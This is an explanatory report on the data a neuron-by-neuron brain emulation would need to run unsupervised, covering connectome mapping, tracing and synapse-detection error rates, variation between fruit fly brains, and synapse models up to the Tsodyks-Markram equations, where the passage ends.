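# What data a neuron-by-neuron brain simulation would need to run unsupervised

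## What a bottom-up brain simulation is and what it must be told

A bottom-up brain simulation is a computer model of a nervous system whose behaviour follows from the properties of its individual neurons and the connections between them. The modeller supplies these parts and the rules by which they interact, then runs the program to see whether behaviour emerges without training the model to copy the animal. The most complete attempts so far are of small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), gives neuron counts of about 300 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, about 100,000 for the zebrafish larva and about 140,000 for the adult fruit fly, compared with 70 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human.

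Researchers want such models mainly because a digital brain would allow experiments that cannot be done on living tissue. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) lists studying brain diseases, early drug testing and more efficient AI among the uses. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes taking up the subject in the hope of making advanced AI safer, but now puts more weight on the models as tools for discovery.

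### The parts

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Protein pores in the membrane, called ion channels, let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through, and many of these channels open only at certain voltages. When the voltage passes a threshold, sodium channels open rapidly, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a few milliseconds. This spike, or action potential, travels down the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to the synapses, where the neuron contacts other cells.

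At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a transmitter. Receptors, proteins on the receiving cell, bind the transmitter and cause ion channels to open. The synapse is excitatory if the resulting current pushes the receiving neuron towards its threshold, and inhibitory if it holds the neuron back. The effect depends on the receptor as well as the transmitter, since the same transmitter can excite through one receptor and inhibit through another. Some neurons also share gap junctions, channels that pass current directly from cell to cell.

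A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, including the number and position of their synapses. To make one with an electron microscope, technicians stain a dead brain with heavy metals, slice it thinly and image the slices. Software then traces each cell through the images, and people correct the tracing. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes how the result is usually summarized as a large, mostly empty matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ counts the synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, sometimes with a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition.

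### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, gives the standard distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. The word "emulation" is borrowed from computer science, where it means running one machine's low-level operations on another.

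They also define simulation and emulation formally. A system with state $x$ and input $I$ changes by a rule $f$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and its output is $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system has its own state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, up to a relabelling of the states.

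The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the full text of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, makes the same distinction and adds an example. A language model trained on someone's diary will imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

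In this vocabulary, a bottom-up simulation is an attempt at emulation, despite its name. The approach is attractive because it requires little theory of how the whole brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a modeller needs only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the "local update rules" that carry the brain from one moment to the next. The modeller doesn't need to know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is. However, the modeller must obtain every low-level value and, without understanding the whole, has few ways of noticing that a value is wrong.

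An emulation at one level of detail is built from parts that are only simulations at the level below. A model neuron, for example, may fire at the right moments without containing any ion channels. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, the consensus at their workshop was for levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons, through membrane currents and ion concentrations, to the concentrations of transmitters and metabolites inside parts of cells. The choice rests on what they call scale separation, the hope that details below some scale don't affect what happens above it, just as an engineer can predict a computer's logic without tracking its electrons. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such scale.

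### The minimum, and what it leaves out

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* sets minimum requirements for an emulation and calls a model that meets them a "minimal brain emulation". Zanichelli and colleagues state on the survey's website that the model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent different cell types, use at least point neurons, and operate at the timescale of spiking. A point neuron has no shape and simply sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. Compartment models are more detailed and divide the cell into connected segments. A model that meets these requirements is a candidate emulation, but the report treats its accuracy as a separate, quantitative matter.

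These conditions do not include plasticity, the change of connections with experience, or neuromodulation. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine or the neuropeptides change how neurons and synapses respond, often at a distance from the cell that released them. The survey grades models on both, but neither is a condition of entry on the website. A model could therefore qualify without being able to learn or become hungry.

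Schons, the survey's project lead, uses a stricter working definition in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. It defines a "biologically faithful" emulation as one that includes the growth and pruning of connections, interacting modulatory systems with feedback, multi-compartment neurons and a virtual body. This list is a better guide than the survey's for a model that has to keep running by itself, though nobody has shown that every item on it is necessary.

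The definition of "whole brain" also varies. The full text of the survey defines it as a model with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. The website and the revised summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* require 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume. For a fruit fly, the 90% threshold allows about 14,000 missing neurons and the 95% threshold about 7,000. From here on, "whole brain" has the website's 95% definition.

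### The unsupervised run

In this report, an unsupervised run is one in which the model receives only sensory input. During the run, nobody feeds in recorded brain activity or retunes the model, and no outside controller chooses its behaviour. Modellers may fit the model to data as much as they like before the run starts. This is a working definition, and the term is not established in the field.

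Some recent demonstrations do not qualify as bottom-up simulations. In September 2026, after the release of a connectome covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and steering robots. Mineault looked into how they worked. The maker of the Beat Saber fly had said that it was overtrained on one track and did not carry over to others, so it made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and Mineault writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point". Mineault judged that getting from sensation to movement through an intact connectome was still a research problem.

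In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a network from the fly connectome, activated its sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. Schons reports that the resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding, and that the model also captured an act of grooming. It did not reproduce flight, learning or song. Reproducing a single response is an achievement, but it is a forgiving test, because the experimenter chooses the input and reads the output before small errors have had much time to grow.

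Over a long run, small errors have time to build up. If a model picks up a small new error every millisecond, and the network multiplies the error it already carries by 0.99 in the same interval, the total never exceeds 100 times the single error. If the factor is 1.01 instead, the total reaches about two million times the single error after one second. Errors in real networks can't grow without limit because firing rates have ceilings, but long before that point the model's activity may no longer resemble anything the animal would do. The problem gets worse when the model's output moves a virtual fly, because one wrong turn changes what the fly sees next and puts the model in situations it wasn't fitted for. If the model's synapses can change, mistaken activity also produces mistaken weights, which persist after the voltages have settled.

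A simulation can't be expected to match a brain exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that two nearly identical starting states drift apart, so a brain is probably not strictly simulable over long periods. Real brains work despite a good deal of noise. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard is that the model's errors should be smaller than this natural noise, so that the run is one the animal might have produced. An unsupervised run needs to meet that standard, with activity and behaviour staying plausible throughout without anyone correcting them.

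### One equation and what it needs

A generic network model makes the list of required measurements concrete. For neuron $i$, with voltage $V_i$:

$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = (E_i - V_i) + g_i(M)\sum_j w_{ij}\, r_{ij}(t - d_{ij}) + I_i(t)$$

When $V_i$ reaches the threshold $\theta_i$, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage drops to a reset value. A second equation lets the connections change:

$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = \eta_{ij}\, L(\text{activity of } j,\ \text{activity of } i,\ M)$$

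Without $g_i$ and the second equation, the model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the usual point neuron of large simulations. It treats the membrane as an electrical circuit that charges with input and leaks back to rest. Neurons that do not spike need a smooth output function in place of the threshold.

The membrane time constant $\tau_i$ sets the speed of the leak. An experimenter measures it by passing a small current into a living cell through an electrode and timing how the voltage settles. The resting level $E_i$ is the voltage without input, and the experimenter finds the firing threshold $\theta_i$ by raising the current until the cell fires. None of these values is fixed for life. In BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain*, the neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall argues that part of memory lies in neurons' excitability, which neurons can reset and which is "kind of invisible" in the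 connectome.

The sum runs over all the neurons $j$ that make synapses onto neuron $i$. The synaptic weight $w_{ij}$ is the size of the voltage change that one spike in $j$ causes in $i$, and the direct way to measure it is to make $j$ fire while recording from $i$. The function $r_{ij}$ is the time course of the response, a curve that rises and decays, and each spike in $j$ adds one copy of it. The crudest models replace the curve with an instant jump, while better ones use a standard mathematical shape with a measured rise and decay time. The delay $d_{ij}$ is the time from the spike in $j$ to the start of the response in $i$. Real synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly when spikes follow each other quickly, so a more detailed model replaces the fixed $w_{ij}$ with a small dynamic system that has its own constants.

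$M$ represents the concentrations of neuromodulators around the cell, and $g_i$ represents their effect on its responsiveness. To fill in this term, a modeller would need to know which cells release each substance, how far it spreads, which neurons have receptors for it, and what those receptors do. Using a single factor is a simplification, since modulators can also shift thresholds and time constants. Current models mostly fix $g_i$ at one, and the revised summary of the 2025 survey lists neuromodulation among the mechanisms they largely omit.

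The external input $I_i(t)$ is zero for most neurons. For a sensory neuron, it is the current that light, sugar or touch produces, so someone has to measure how the stimulus becomes current. The model also needs rules for converting motor neuron spikes into muscle force.

In the second equation, $L$ is the learning rule, the function that determines the conditions under which a synapse strengthens or weakens. In one well-known family of rules, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. The learning rate $\eta_{ij}$ sets how much the synapse changes per event. Even with the right rule, a model fly would overwrite its memories as quickly as it formed them if the rate were ten times too high. The equation leaves out rewiring, in which synapses appear and disappear. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026), a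 review, describes rewiring as apparently ubiquitous in the brain and argues that choosing the right level of abstraction for large simulations requires understanding the detailed processes.

The 2024 fly model is much simpler than these equations. According to Mineault, every neuron in it had the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and delay. Each weight was the signed synapse count times one global constant, which the modellers found by trial and error. The model had no modulation, and its learning rate was zero. It still made some correct predictions, which is good evidence that a fly's wiring determines much of what it does, at least over short stretches of innate behaviour.

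Filling in the equation properly takes far more numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues put the fly's synapse count at about 50 million, which means 50 million weights if each synapse has its own. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, or 14 million to 1.4 billion for a whole fly. Computers can hold that many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that works on whole brain emulation, calls the resulting difficulty of turning a connectome into something that works the "functionalization problem".

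The equations also need starting values. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a brain's state in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and phosphorylation patterns (chemical tags that switch proteins on and off). A modeller can start a generic fly brain from rest and let the network settle, but can't do this for a particular animal with its own memories.

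Electron micrographs provide hints about some of this. Sandberg and Bostrom note that synapses with a thick density on the receiving side are mainly excitatory, while those with a thin one appear to be inhibitory. Large, dark-cored vesicles (the packets that hold transmitter) indicate neuropeptides, but not which ones. They also note that "silent" synapses, which lack a key receptor in their membrane, look the same as working ones in micrographs. In 2008 they judged that estimating a model's parameters from the images was the hardest and least understood step in interpreting a brain scan.

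The table sorts the parameters by how many separate values a model needs. "Cell type" in the third column assumes that neurons of one class are alike enough to share a value, which may not fully hold. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that sharing data between equivalent cells would help with small animals, but thought that in larger brains a modeller would probably have to treat every neuron as unique.

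| Parameter class | What it is | Needed per | In an electron-microscope connectome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring ($A_{ij}$) | Which neurons connect, with how many synapses and where | Synapse | Yes |
| Gap junctions | Direct electrical contacts and their conductance | Pair of neurons | Contacts only at very fine resolution; conductance no |
| Sign of the connection | Excitation or inhibition | Cell type, sometimes synapse | Partly, by inference from appearance |
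| Synaptic weight ($w_{ij}$) | Voltage change per spike | Synapse | No; synapse number and size serve as stand-ins |
| Response time course ($r_{ij}$) | Rise and decay of the response | Pair of cell types | No |
| Delay ($d_{ij}$) | Time from spike to response | Connection | Path length yes, conduction speed no |
| Short-term dynamics | Brief weakening or strengthening with repeated use | Pair of cell types | No |
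| Membrane values ($\tau_i$, $E_i$, $\theta_i$, reset) | Speed of leak, resting level, firing threshold, voltage after a spike | Cell type; neuron where excitability shifts | No |
| Shape and ion channels | Geometry of the cell and the channels along it, for compartment models | Neuron for shape, cell type for channels | Shape yes, channels no |
| Modulation ($M$, $g_i$) | Release, spread, receptors and effects of neuromodulators | Cell type | Mostly no; some vesicles give hints |
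| Learning rule ($L$) | How activity and chemical signals change a synapse | Pair of cell types | No |
| Learning rate ($\eta_{ij}$) | Size of the change per event | Pair of cell types, perhaps synapse | No |
| Rewiring | Rules for the growth and loss of synapses | Cell type | No; the map is a single snapshot |
| Links to the body ($I_i$ and motor output) | Conversion of stimuli into current and of spikes into force | Sensory or motor cell type | Some cell identities yes, conversions no |
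| Starting state | Voltages, concentrations and receptor states at the first moment | Neuron and synapse | No |

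## The wiring diagram: which neurons connect

Wiring is the only row in the table above that an electron-microscope connectome could in principle fill completely. The adult fly maps include nearly every neuron, but fewer than half of the synapses in the images have a known cell on both sides. How much this harms a simulation depends on which synapses are missing.

### Making a connectome

Before slicing a brain, technicians preserve its structure with chemicals and embed it in resin. They image it with electrons because visible light is too coarse to show such small details. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, reports that fine nerve fibres are under 200 nanometres wide and that the gap between two cells at a synapse is 10 to 20 nanometres.

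*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to get the images. In one, a machine cuts the sample into thin slices and collects them on tape for the microscope. In the other, the microscope images the top of a block, a machine removes the top layer, and the cycle repeats. The first method can lose slices. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) mapped about a cubic millimetre of tissue from nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the machine if it was about to lose several slices in a row, because nobody can reliably follow a thin fibre across such a gap.

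Software then aligns the images and traces the cells. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one tracing program, the flood-filling network, which starts at a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object. The output is many fragments, which other software joins where they seem to fit. Another network looks for synapses and records each one as a pair of points, a release site on one cell and a receiving site on the other. Finally, proofreaders check the traced cells, attaching pieces the software left apart and cutting away pieces it wrongly attached.

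### What one entry records

In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues present FlyWire, a connectome of a whole adult female fly brain. Each entry in its matrix is the number of synapses in one connection. Most connections have fewer than ten synapses, but 15,837 have more than a hundred, and the largest has more than 2,400.

In insects such as flies, a release site usually faces several receiving cells, and the map counts each pairing as a separate synapse. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) detected 46 million release sites and 312 million receiving sites, or about seven per release site.

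Whether two neurons count as connected depends partly on a threshold the analyst chooses. Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only if it has at least five synapses, which leaves 2.7 million connections in FlyWire. This threshold removes most of the synapses that the software detected falsely, because random errors rarely produce several false synapses between the same two cells. It also removes real but weak connections, and a companion study of the fly's optic lobes found a threshold of two more suitable there.

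The matrix also discards the location of each synapse, which the underlying data include. A single count doesn't show whether the synapses are clustered on one branch or spread over the cell. This matters because some large fly neurons consist of parts that work somewhat independently. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that such parts, instead of whole cells, should perhaps be the nodes of the network. CT1, an inhibitory cell in the fly's visual system, has 6,399 downstream partners, and a point-neuron model built from the matrix alone would combine all its inputs into one voltage. FlyWire also omits electrical synapses, because its images are too coarse to show them.

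### Errors in tracing and in finding synapses

A false split cuts a neuron in two. The piece beyond the cut loses its link to the cell body, and its synapses are missing from the matrix. A false merge joins parts of two neurons and assigns one of them inputs or outputs that belong to the other. Merges are probably worse for a simulation because they create pathways between circuits that may be unrelated.

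In the mouse sample, the first automatic pass left 17,753 neurons fused into 7,050 objects, and Bae and colleagues had to separate almost all of them. Such false merges can be much rarer. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert checked 500 neurons of one type and found a false merge in six of them.

Splits mostly affect the thinnest parts of a cell. Many excitatory synapses in the mammalian cortex sit on spines, tiny knobs that stick out from a dendrite on a narrow neck. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* cites estimates that tracing leaves 10 to 15% of spine heads detached. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* notes that the axons of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons in CA3, are thinner than the dendrites and more prone to errors.

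Synapse detection has its own errors, and researchers measure them against small blocks that people have marked by hand. Precision is the share of detected synapses that are real, and recall is the share of real synapses that the software detects. The two combine into a single score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the mouse sample, precision was 96% and recall 89%. Both were lower in the flies, with 87% precision and 78% recall for the female brain and cord, and 82% precision and 81% recall for the male. So in the male map, the software missed nearly one in five real synapses, and nearly one in five of the synapses it reported do not exist.

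To check the tracing, Dorkenwald and colleagues had 826 finished neurons proofread again and compared the two versions. The average $F_1$ score was 99.2% by volume. This score can be high even when many receiving sites are missing, because most of a neuron's volume is in its thick branches, while most of its receiving sites are on thin twigs that add little volume. In the same dataset, 93.7% of release sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of receiving sites do. The test also can't detect an error that both rounds of proofreading missed.

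For a simulation, the most useful figure is the share of detected synapses with a known cell on both sides, because only those synapses can go in the matrix. Berg and colleagues recommend it as the standard measure of completeness. The share is 40.1% for the male fly and only 18% for the female brain-and-cord map. The 125 million connections in Januszewski and Jain's announcement of the male map are these synapses, out of 312 million detected. If detection errors and tracing errors are independent, the male fly's matrix contains about a third of its real synapses.

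More proofreading raises completeness only slowly at this stage because the remaining pieces are tiny and very numerous. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that automatically attached 200,000 of these fragments, which would have taken people about four years. This raised completeness by only 1.3 percentage points.

### How the errors add up

When 60% of the synapses are lost, the share of connections lost depends on how many synapses each connection has. Suppose each synapse has an independent 40% chance of making it into the matrix. A connection with 20 synapses would then show about eight, and have a 95% chance of passing the five-synapse threshold. A connection with ten would have only a 37% chance of passing, although it would almost always leave at least one synapse in the data. Real losses are less even, because when a twig is detached, all of its synapses are lost together.

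Behaviour depends on chains of connections, and losses compound along a chain. If the map contains each connection with probability $p$, it contains a complete chain of $k$ connections with probability $p^k$. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, the developers of FlyWire's synapse detector report an accuracy of about 95% for connections of five synapses or more. The table uses that figure as $p$ and compares it with 80% and with the 37% from the example above.

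| Chance that the map contains each connection | Path of three | Path of four |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 81% |
| 80% | 51% | 41% |
| 37% | 5% | 2% |

Brains usually have several routes between two points, which reduces the problem. If there are three independent routes of four connections each, and each connection has an 80% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one route survives intact is 79%. But a simulation also needs to reproduce the balance between routes. If a missing route was inhibitory, the model's response could be too strong or even in the wrong direction.

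Missing synapses do little damage if every connection loses the same share of them, because each neuron's inputs stay in proportion and one global constant, like the one in the 2024 fly model, can compensate. Uneven losses are harder to correct, and completeness varies between brain regions. In the input region of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, completeness differs by 6% between the left and right sides of the FlyWire brain.

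Long axons make everything harder. The median neuron that lies wholly within the fly's brain has 0.685 millimetres of fibre. By contrast, *Collaborative augmented reconstruction of 3D neuron morphology in mouse and human brains* reports a total of 84.8 centimetres for 20 projection neurons, the kind that send axons to distant regions, or about 42 millimetres each. If false splits occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per millimetre, the chance that a neuron of length $L$ has none is

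$$P(\text{no split}) = e^{-\lambda L}$$

With one split every 10 millimetres, 93% of fly neurons of median length would have no splits, but only 1.5% of the projection neurons would have none. With one split every 100 millimetres, 66% of the projection neurons would have no splits.

The position of a split matters as well as the number of splits, because a split near the cell body disconnects everything beyond it. On an unbranched fibre, the average share still attached to the cell body is $(1 - e^{-\lambda L})/\lambda L$. For the 42-millimetre neuron, that is 23% at the higher error rate and 82% at the lower one. Branching helps, since a split in one branch leaves the others attached. The lower rate is a tenth of the higher one, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* credits the latest AI tracing methods with improvements of about that size on key error rates.

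These rates are only illustrative, but the mouse sample gives an idea of the work involved. Bae and colleagues report 100 to 1,000 corrections for each axon that proofreaders extended. The longest excitatory axon they recovered was 18.9 millimetres, less than half the length of the average projection neuron above.

### What exists in 2026

A scanned brain is a stack of images. Software then traces the cells automatically, which produces fragments with errors. The matrix is fit for a simulation only after people have proofread the brain by checking its cells. News reports often call a brain "mapped" when the work has reached only an early stage.

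A brain that has been traced automatically can still need extensive proofreading. Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, scanned and traced a 7-day-old zebrafish larva and detected 39 million synapses, of which they estimate that 15% are false. Before proofreading, no neurons were fully reconstructed. In a typical region, software could follow the receiving side of over 30% of synapses back to a cell body, but the sending side of fewer than 2%, so the connection matrix was at least 98% empty. Proofreading a cell takes between ten minutes and an hour, and the team had done about 1,500.

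| Map | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, about ten maps | About 300 neurons and 10,000 synapses each | Proofread |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,016 neurons, 548,000 synapses | Proofread |
| Adult female fly, brain (FlyWire, 2024) | 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses | Proofread |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | About 156,000 neurons | Proofread, some cells only roughly |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,691 neurons, 125 million synapses | Proofread |
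| Zebrafish larva (Petkova and colleagues) | At least 116,000 neurons | Traced; about 1,500 cells proofread |
| Zebrafish larva (Fish Fire&Wire) | About 140,000 neurons | Traced; proofreading under way |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | 84,035 separated neurons, 524 million detected synapses | Traced; 1,433 neurons with proofread axons |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | About 16,000 neurons | Traced; 104 neurons proofread |

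The larval fly figures come from Dattaro's *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement*. The male fly map, the largest proofread connectome so far, appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Cell* in September 2026.

On its *Fish Fire&Wire* page, Janelia describes the map of a second zebrafish as the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate, but says the map is incomplete and annotators are putting in about 35 person-years to finish it. The map is especially valuable because the same fish's brain activity was recorded before the team sliced the brain. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread zebrafish map as upcoming.

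No wiring diagram comes close to covering a whole mammalian brain. In the mouse sample, fewer than 2% of the separated neurons have proofread axons, and the human sample is about a millionth of a brain. Simulations of mammalian cortex therefore have to use statistical rules to fill in most of their wiring.

The fly maps are incomplete too. The female brain-and-cord map lacks the lamina, the first processing layer behind the eye, and so omits about 9,390 neurons. To simulate that fly's vision, a modeller would have to take the missing cells from FlyWire, a map of a different fly.

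### Whose connectome

Borrowing cells works only if flies are wired alike, and they mostly are. Schlegel and colleagues tested this in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024) by comparing both halves of the FlyWire brain with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female's brain. FlyWire has more than 32,000 neurons that lie wholly in the central brain, and the counts on its left and right sides differed by only 27.

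Of the connections between cell types in the hemibrain, where a type may include one neuron or many, 53% also appeared in FlyWire. For comparison, about 60% of connections matched between the two sides of the FlyWire brain. Most of the mismatches involve very weak connections. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of FlyWire, while one with more than ten synapses appeared over 90% of the time. These stronger connections are 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses.

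The number of synapses in a connection is less repeatable than the existence of the connection. A 30-synapse connection in the hemibrain has 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of such connections have fewer than 13. Mapping errors cause some of this variation. When Schlegel and colleagues simulated the effects of missed synapses and incomplete tracing, about 65% of the variation between hemispheres fell within the range that these errors alone would produce. They advise against treating differences of 30% or less as meaningful. Some unusual differences are real, such as a descending neuron that receives 34 synapses from a particular partner on the right side of FlyWire and none on the left or in the hemibrain.

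A typical map therefore gives a reliable list of the fly's strong connections and a rough idea of their size. That may be enough to simulate innate behaviour. The 2024 fly model used the wiring of one female, and its predictions about feeding held up in other flies. *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome* shows that in the fly's smell system, neurons of the same type differ in their connections as much within one brain as between two brains. If a fly can function with that much variation within its own brain, a model probably doesn't need to match one particular fly. Running the same model on several flies' maps would test this directly, by showing whether the behaviour changes.

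The map has to come from the same sex as the simulated animal. Berg and colleagues found 7,205 cell types that look the same in male and female brains, 114 that differ in shape, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. Differences between the sexes can change behaviour. For example, one type of neuron that responds to courtship song looks the same in both sexes, but in females it connects to the neurons that open the vaginal plate for mating, and in males it connects to a male-only type from a group that promotes courtship and aggression. Some apparent sex differences, however, may come from how a map was made. Some connections in the smell system seemed to differ between the sexes until the team added the hemibrain, a female map that matched the male one. FlyWire, the other female map, was the outlier, probably because of how its makers imaged and traced it.

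Researchers have long relied on a map of a typical worm out of necessity. The original connectome took a decade and combined data from more than one animal. This worked because each worm has nearly the same set of neurons, which biologists can identify by name. The later maps cover both sexes and five stages of development, so few pairs of worms are directly comparable. Worm connections may also be less repeatable than the fly's strong ones, because the worm has 10,000 synapses across several thousand connections, an average of only two or three each. In flies, connections that small are the least likely to recur.

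The case for a typical map is weaker where wiring is random or learned, as in the fly's mushroom body. Its main cells, the Kenyon cells, number about 2,600 per side in FlyWire but 1,917 in the hemibrain. Each samples the incoming smell signals largely at random, so the same smell activates a different set of cells in each fly. When a fly learns to avoid a smell, the output synapses of the cells activated by that smell change. Copying those changes into another fly's wiring would attach the memory to the wrong smells. Averaging several flies would be no better, because it would give each Kenyon cell a blend of inputs that no real fly has.

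A modeller who wants to simulate a generic fly can use any fly's mushroom body and let the model learn from scratch. To reproduce what a particular fly has learned, the modeller needs that fly's connectome.

In mammals, the same problem could extend to much more of the brain, because of the cortex. Jain and Lichtman point out that brains inherit part of their structure and modify it through experience, and experience can modify the cortex of a mouse or a person far more than a fly's feeding circuit. Individual cortical neurons also lack the one-to-one counterparts in other animals that make a fly's neurons easy to match. How much cortical wiring differs between individuals at this level of detail is still unknown, because the mouse and human samples each come from a single individual. Wiring drawn from statistical rules might be enough for a model of a typical mouse, but almost certainly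 not for one that has to retain what a particular mouse learned.

If a simulation uses an individual animal's own wiring, researchers must also record that animal's activity and behaviour before they map the wiring, because mapping destroys the brain. The mouse team recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons while the animal watched videos, then matched the recorded cells to those in the electron-microscope images.

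## What each synapse does when a signal arrives

Even a perfect wiring diagram would not show how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits, or how its effect changes when spikes arrive in quick succession. The network equation represents these properties with the weight $w_{ij}$ and the response curve $r_{ij}$. Both result from a chain of chemical steps, and electron micrographs show the structures that carry out those steps much better than they show how those structures perform.

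### From spike to current

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, it opens calcium channels and calcium flows in. Vesicles sit at release sites, places on the membrane where a vesicle can fuse and empty its transmitter into the gap. Calcium triggers the fusion, but unreliably, so a site may release a vesicle after one spike and nothing after the next. The transmitter then opens channels on the receiving cell, and the current through them is

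$$I(t) = g(t)\,(E_{\text{rev}} - V)$$

Here $V$ is the receiving cell's voltage and $g(t)$ is the conductance, which measures how easily current passes. After a short delay, the conductance roughly follows the curve $e^{-t/\tau_{\text{decay}}} - e^{-t/\tau_{\text{rise}}}$, which rises quickly and fades more slowly. The reversal potential $E_{\text{rev}}$ is the voltage at which no net current flows through the open channels. It is near 0 millivolts (mV) for typical excitatory channels and about −70 mV for many inhibitory ones.

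The reversal potential makes a synapse's effect depend on the receiving cell's voltage. If that voltage rises from −60 to −50 mV, the force driving an excitatory current falls from 60 to 50 mV, while the force driving an inhibitory current doubles from 10 to 20 mV. A model with fixed weights lacks this automatic strengthening of inhibition, which helps prevent runaway activity in a real network.

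Because transmitter comes in packets, the response comes in steps, and neuroscientists call this quantal release. Three numbers set its size: the number of release sites $N$, the probability $p$ that a spike releases a vesicle at a given site, and the response $q$ to one vesicle. If the sites act independently,

$$\text{mean} = Npq, \qquad \text{variance} = Np(1-p)q^2$$

and the chance that a spike releases nothing at all is $(1-p)^N$.

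Suppose connections A and B each have ten release sites and a mean response of 0.5 mV. In A, $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.1 mV. In B, $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.5 mV. The standard deviation is 0.16 mV for A and 0.47 mV for B. A fails completely on about one in a thousand spikes, and B on about one in three. A model that stores only the mean would treat A and B as the same connection.

In flies, a release site usually faces several cells, so a single release or failure should affect all of them at once. A model that draws a separate random number for each connection would produce the right amount of noise but would wrongly make it independent across those cells.

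Experimenters can work out $N$, $p$ and $q$ from the fluctuations. Rearranging the two formulas gives

$$\text{variance} = q \times \text{mean} - \frac{\text{mean}^2}{N}$$

Experimenters record from a connected pair of living cells, change $p$ by changing the calcium in the bath, and plot the variance of the responses against their mean. The initial slope of the curve is $q$, and its bend gives $N$. The sensitivity of $p$ to calcium also makes published values hard to apply to a living brain. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*, a comparison of rodent and human recordings, cites a total calcium concentration as low as 1.2 millimolar in human cerebrospinal fluid and warns that both calcium and temperature affect release probability. A weight measured in a cool dish with more calcium than that therefore differs from the weight in the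 animal.

### Five spikes instead of one

Each spike uses up some of the vesicles that are ready for release, so the next response tends to be smaller (short-term depression). Calcium left over from one spike can also make release more likely at the next (facilitation). Both effects usually fade within a few seconds, unlike the lasting changes that store memories.

The standard description is the Tsodyks-Markram model, named after two neuroscientists. $R_n$ is the fraction of vesicles ready just before spike number $n$, and $u_n$ is the fraction of those that the spike releases. For spikes separated by a time $\Delta t$,

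$$u_{n+1} = U + (1-U)\,u_n\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_f}$$

$$R_{n+1} = 1 - \big[1 - R_n(1-u_n)\big]\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_r}$$

and the average response to spike $n$ is $Nq\,u_n R_n$. After a long rest, $R_1 = 1$ and $u_1 = U$. $U$ is then the same as the release probability $p$, and the first response is $Npq$, as before. The first equation describes facilitation, which fades with time constant $\tau_f$. The second describes depression, with vesicles recovering at a rate set by $\tau_r$.

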